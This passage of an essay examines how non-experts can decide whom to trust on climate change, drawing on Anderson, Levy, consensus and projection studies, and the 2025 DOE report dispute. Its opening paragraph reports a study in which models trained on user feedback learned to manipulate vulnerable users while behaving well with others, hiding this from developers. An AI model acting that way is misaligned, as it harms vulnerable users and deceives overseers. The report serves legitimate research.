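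Training on users' reactions may be riskier than training on paid raters' judgments. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

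## Do the cues settle the dispute over climate change?

Climate change is a hard test for Goldman's cues, because most people can't assess the science and some well-qualified scientists reject the majority's conclusions. Most scientists think that the earth is warming, mainly because people burn fossil fuels, and that the warming does serious harm. Contrarians dispute at least one of these claims. Some deny that people are the main cause, while others accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet but expect less warming or less harm than most scientists do.

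### Judging the science by web search

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can work out whom to believe about climate change. She wants to show that a democracy can base its policies on science most voters can't follow. Voters have to judge whether speakers are expert, honest and willing to answer criticism, and whether the speakers who pass these tests agree.

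Anderson ranks expertise from lowest to highest: laypeople, people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, outsiders with a relevant skill such as statistics, scientists trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose work their colleagues build on, and the field's leaders. The weight a layperson should give to testimony rises most steeply over the last few steps.

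Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading statistics and misrepresenting opponents. Anderson also distrusts people who avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. For example, a creationist says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species, and a palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the creationist just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that it isn't an answer. But if the creationist says two of the animals were reptiles, the reply passes Anderson's test, although it is false.

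Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, and to accept it once nearly all experts agree, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

She tried her method in April 2010 by searching for "global warming" and using only the first few results and the prominent links from them, which mostly meant Wikipedia. She learned that 32 national science academies endorsed the theory. She also found the Oregon Petition, a statement against it with more than 31,000 claimed signers. Only 3,697 of them claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

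The search was easy because other people had already collected the evidence and put it where Anderson would find it. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics produces a confusing mass of terminology and no clear report of what experts think. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide better summaries, and so conceded that her method depends on such summaries.

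### What the consensus studies counted

Researchers have measured agreement by reading papers and by asking scientists. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change. About 66% took no position on whether people were causing warming, 33% endorsed the idea, and 1% rejected it or were uncertain. The well-known 97% figure leaves out the papers with no position. When scientists rated their own papers, the figure was almost the same.

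David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 of the abstracts stated that people had caused most of the recent warming. This is a fair complaint about what "endorsed" meant, but they counted every paper that didn't state this as failing to agree. Few papers on lung cancer treatments state that smoking is the main cause of the disease. The economist Richard Tol argued that the raters had made mistakes and that the true figure was about 91%, though he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation.

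In 2021 Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined 3,000 papers drawn at random from about 88,000 published since 2012, and found 892 that endorsed human causation and four that were sceptical of it. Their headline figure of more than 99% counts papers with no position as part of the consensus, which is questionable, but leaving those papers out makes little difference.

The same year, Krista Myers and colleagues reported a survey of earth scientists. Of the 2,780 who replied, 91% said that warming was mostly due to people. Among the 153 whose publications confirmed that they were climate experts, 98.7% said so. Only about a quarter of the scientists contacted replied, and dissenters may have been less likely to do so. But even if dissenting experts were only a third as likely to reply as other experts, they would make up less than 4% of the experts contacted.

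Contrarians can accept these figures but attribute them to groupthink or to journals rejecting sound papers by dissenters. Anderson replies that, if journals did this, the dissenters could have published a substantial collection of the rejected papers with the reviewers' comments, and they have not. This is a good reply, but a layperson shown such a collection would still need an expert to judge whether the papers were sound.

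These studies provide strong evidence about the cause of warming but much less about how harmful it will be, which is what the most prominent contrarians now dispute.

### Did the projections come true?

Past projections provide evidence that doesn't depend on how scientists influence one another. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed trend to within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

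A projection can fail because the model gets the climate wrong or because the modelers guessed wrongly about future emissions. For example, the middle scenario that NASA's James Hansen published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too much of the industrial gases called halocarbons. When the researchers allowed for errors in the assumed emissions, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming. The correction is reasonable, since climate models aren't meant to predict emissions. But a novice has to trust the researchers to make it properly, and someone who already suspects them may see it as an excuse.

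The projections scored 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Anyone making one of the later projections could have scored well by extending the existing warming trend. The projections from the early 1970s are more impressive, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

One of the four researchers works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, so a suspicious reader might want a test from the other side of the dispute. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) comes close to providing one. It examines 16 projections that the oil company's scientists reported in internal memos and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Ten were consistent with later temperatures, or 12 after correcting for emissions and other influences on the climate. The projections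 averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from academic and government models.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to people suing oil companies, but anyone can read ExxonMobil's documents. The company's results are not fully independent of academic science, because four of the projections came from outside sources and university researchers helped with most of the others. Still, the company had strong reason to hope for a different answer. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been reporting such predictions for more than 20 years.

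### Who gains from doubt?

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few physicists who had made their careers in the Cold War disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute millions of dollars for medical research. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". The industry only had to make the safety of cigarettes look uncertain, not prove that they were safe.

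A novice will find it hard to detect this kind of influence by checking studies one at a time. Levy points out that tobacco companies paid for research on real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Each study could be accurate while the whole programme misled people about what usually causes the disease. Looking for payments also misses other motives. Oreskes and Conway think that Seitz and his allies acted largely from a fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism.

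Contrarians reply that climate scientists need grants. Defenders of the consensus often say that anyone who overturned it would become famous, but Levy thinks this argument is hasty. Strong evidence against such a broad theory would take many laboratories years to gather, and a dissenter might never get the money to start. This is true of a lone dissenter at a university, but oil companies could afford the work. ExxonMobil ran its own climate research, and its results agreed with those of other climate scientists.

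### Five experts against eighty-five

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a report by five scientists chosen by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. It concludes that warming from carbon dioxide seems to do less economic harm than people commonly believe, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The Trump administration wanted to repeal the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal climate rules depended on that finding.

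The five have real credentials. John Christy and Roy Spencer produce a well-known satellite temperature record, and Judith Curry led the school of earth and atmospheric sciences at Georgia Tech. Steven Koonin is a physicist who served in Barack Obama's energy department, and Ross McKitrick is an economist who has published criticisms of climate research. At least three of them therefore place high in Anderson's ranking, and a novice can't dismiss them as unqualified.

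How Wright chose them is more revealing. The blogger "and Then There's Physics" says in *The new DOE climate report* that someone asked ten years earlier who would write such a report could have named many of them, because there are so few contrarians. If 3% of climate scientists are contrarians, a random group of five climate scientists would include at least one only 14% of the time.

More than 85 scientists answered within the 30 days allowed for comments. In *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) accuse the five of selecting data and citing research misleadingly. They also point out that nearly 11% of the report's citations are to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's main 2021 report on climate science. But members of a small minority have few other people to cite.

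In September the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). It concludes that the EPA's 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it is now even stronger. This conclusion matters more to the dispute than the consensus studies do because it concerns harm.

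The contrarians responded to their critics, unlike Anderson's creationist. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) welcomed Dessler and Kopp's review as the kind of exchange the group had hoped for, and described changes she had drafted to the sections on the sun, hurricanes and tornadoes. But she would not change any of the conclusions, and she accused the American Meteorological Society, which had also criticized the report, of "consensus enforcement".

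A layperson can assess some of this exchange directly. Dessler and Kopp object that the report tests climate models on the American Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet. Curry replies that the region is economically important and that the models perform poorly there. The region's economic importance gives farmers a reason to care about the models' errors, but it doesn't make the region a good test of whether the models simulate global warming accurately.

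Their argument about sea level is harder to follow. The report found no obvious acceleration in American tide gauges taken together. Dessler and Kopp reply that the gauges do show one, and that the global rate of rise has more than doubled in about 30 years. Curry cites a new paper in which about 95% of suitable locations showed no statistically significant acceleration. But an acceleration can be too small to detect at most single locations and still be clear when researchers combine the data. Suppose 100 independent gauges each have a true acceleration half as large as the standard error, the typical size of the random error. About 92 of them would show nothing significant, but the average of all 100 would be about five of its own standard errors above zero. Real gauges are not independent, so combining them helps less. A reader who knows some statistics can see that Curry's figure does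 not refute her critics, but other readers see only that both sides have an answer.

The government's procedure was easier to judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Wright picked the five shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. Smith (2026), in *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*, adds that the group met in secret at least 18 times. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken a 1972 law requiring advisory committees to work in the open. The ruling gives a novice a reason not to treat the report as the result of normal scientific review, though it doesn't show that the report's claims are false. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February anyway,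 relying mainly on legal arguments.

### Levy's argument against the cues

Levy has no doubt that the contrarians are wrong, and he accepts that Goldman's cues are real signs of reliability. But he denies that they can show a novice which side deserves trust. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who believe contrarians use the cues too. They respect credentials, look for agreement and discount experts they think are biased, but they rely on different institutions to tell them who is qualified and who is biased.
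2. To show that one side uses the cues better, a novice would have to settle further questions, such as whether climate scientists defer to one another too much, or whether oil money distorts research more than government grants do.
3. Answering those questions reliably takes detailed knowledge of the field, which novices lack by definition.
4. Even experts are unreliable when they settle questions outside their own fields. Novices who try are at least as unreliable, so learning that a belief came from such a judgement is a reason to doubt it.
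5. The cues can therefore extend trust that people already have to new experts and claims, but they cannot provide a foundation for it.

A Harvard degree gives a climate scientist credibility with someone who trusts Harvard, but not with someone who thinks that Harvard punishes dissent. Levy says that viewers of Fox News and readers of *The New York Times* both respond rationally when a source they trust introduces someone as an expert, and that hardly any of them check further, but one group started with better sources.

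A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could look for long-standing links between teachers, students and the people who cite them, because real experts would have such links and unreliable dissenters would not. Levy agrees that this exposes cranks. But sophisticated contrarians can recruit scientists who have these links, and blame gatekeeping for how few of them there are. It is no easier for novices to spot experts who speak outside their field. Johnny Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Climate science uses a great deal of physics, so being a physicist doesn't show that Happer is an outsider.

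### Do the cues fail, or do they only fail to persuade?

Levy is right that a cue's strength depends on what a person already trusts, because people differ over how likely it is that a whole field shares a bias. Consider two people who both start out thinking that human-caused warming is as likely to be true as false. The first thinks there is a 5% chance that climate scientists would agree on it even if it were false, and can be up to 95% confident after learning that they agree. The second puts that chance at 90% and should be at most 53% confident. Both have used the cue correctly, so if the second person has made a mistake, it is in the 90% estimate.

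But people can have evidence about that 90% too, and some of it comes from sources that contrarians have reason to trust. Christy and Spencer's own satellite record shows the lower atmosphere warming by about 0.15°C per decade. ExxonMobil's scientists projected the warming that followed. Curry herself describes her group's view as a minority one. Someone who believes that climate scientists invented the warming has to explain why those scientists' opponents measured it too. A novice can use this evidence without trusting the institutions in dispute, so step 2 of Levy's argument is too strong. Even without measuring how much climate scientists defer to one another, the novice can see that deference can't explain everything.

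Levy could answer that this still extends trust from Christy and Spencer to the people they disagree with. That is true, but it means that someone who starts by trusting the wrong people can sometimes reach the right conclusion. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the standard temperature records, set up Berkeley Earth to check them, partly with money from a foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it. But Muller was an expert who did the work himself. The contrarian blogger Anthony Watts had promised in 2011 to accept whatever Muller found, but he rejected the results. His refusal does not show that the evidence was weak.

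In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues reported an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimates of how many scientists agree became much more accurate. The message had more effect on people who trusted climate scientists less, partly because their estimates had been further off. Many people had not known how many scientists agree, which is hard to reconcile with Levy's view that hardly anyone needs to be told to use the cues. But belief in climate change rose only very slightly, as one would expect if most people who distrust scientists have other reasons for their distrust.

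The cues therefore give a novice good grounds for believing that people are warming the planet, whether or not they convince committed contrarians. They also favour the National Academies over the five authors on whether the warming is harmful. They are much weaker guides to how large the economic damage will be, because there is no long record of successful forecasts to check, and the answer depends partly on how people adapt. Levy's claim that a novice would need an expert's knowledge is much more convincing on such questions.

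### Making trust easier to place

Levy would make the sources novices already use more trustworthy rather than try to teach novices to choose experts. As towns grew, he notes, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges that let strangers do business. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

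Anderson also wants to change what people see, though she thinks the main problem is that they don't use abilities they already have. She cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of articles on climate change in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether it was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. Editors could stop giving contrarians equal space, and readers wouldn't have to learn any rules for judging experts for this to happen.

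But someone has to decide which sources are reliable, so Levy's proposal leaves the novice's problem to editors, regulators and officials, who, he recognizes, might abuse this power. In 2025 the US government used its authority to promote five contrarians over the scientists it had dismissed, and a citizen who had learned to trust official reports would have been misled. The 1972 law on advisory committees is safer because it requires balanced membership and open meetings without asking a judge to decide who is right about the climate. However, it works slowly, and the ruling came six months after the department published the report.
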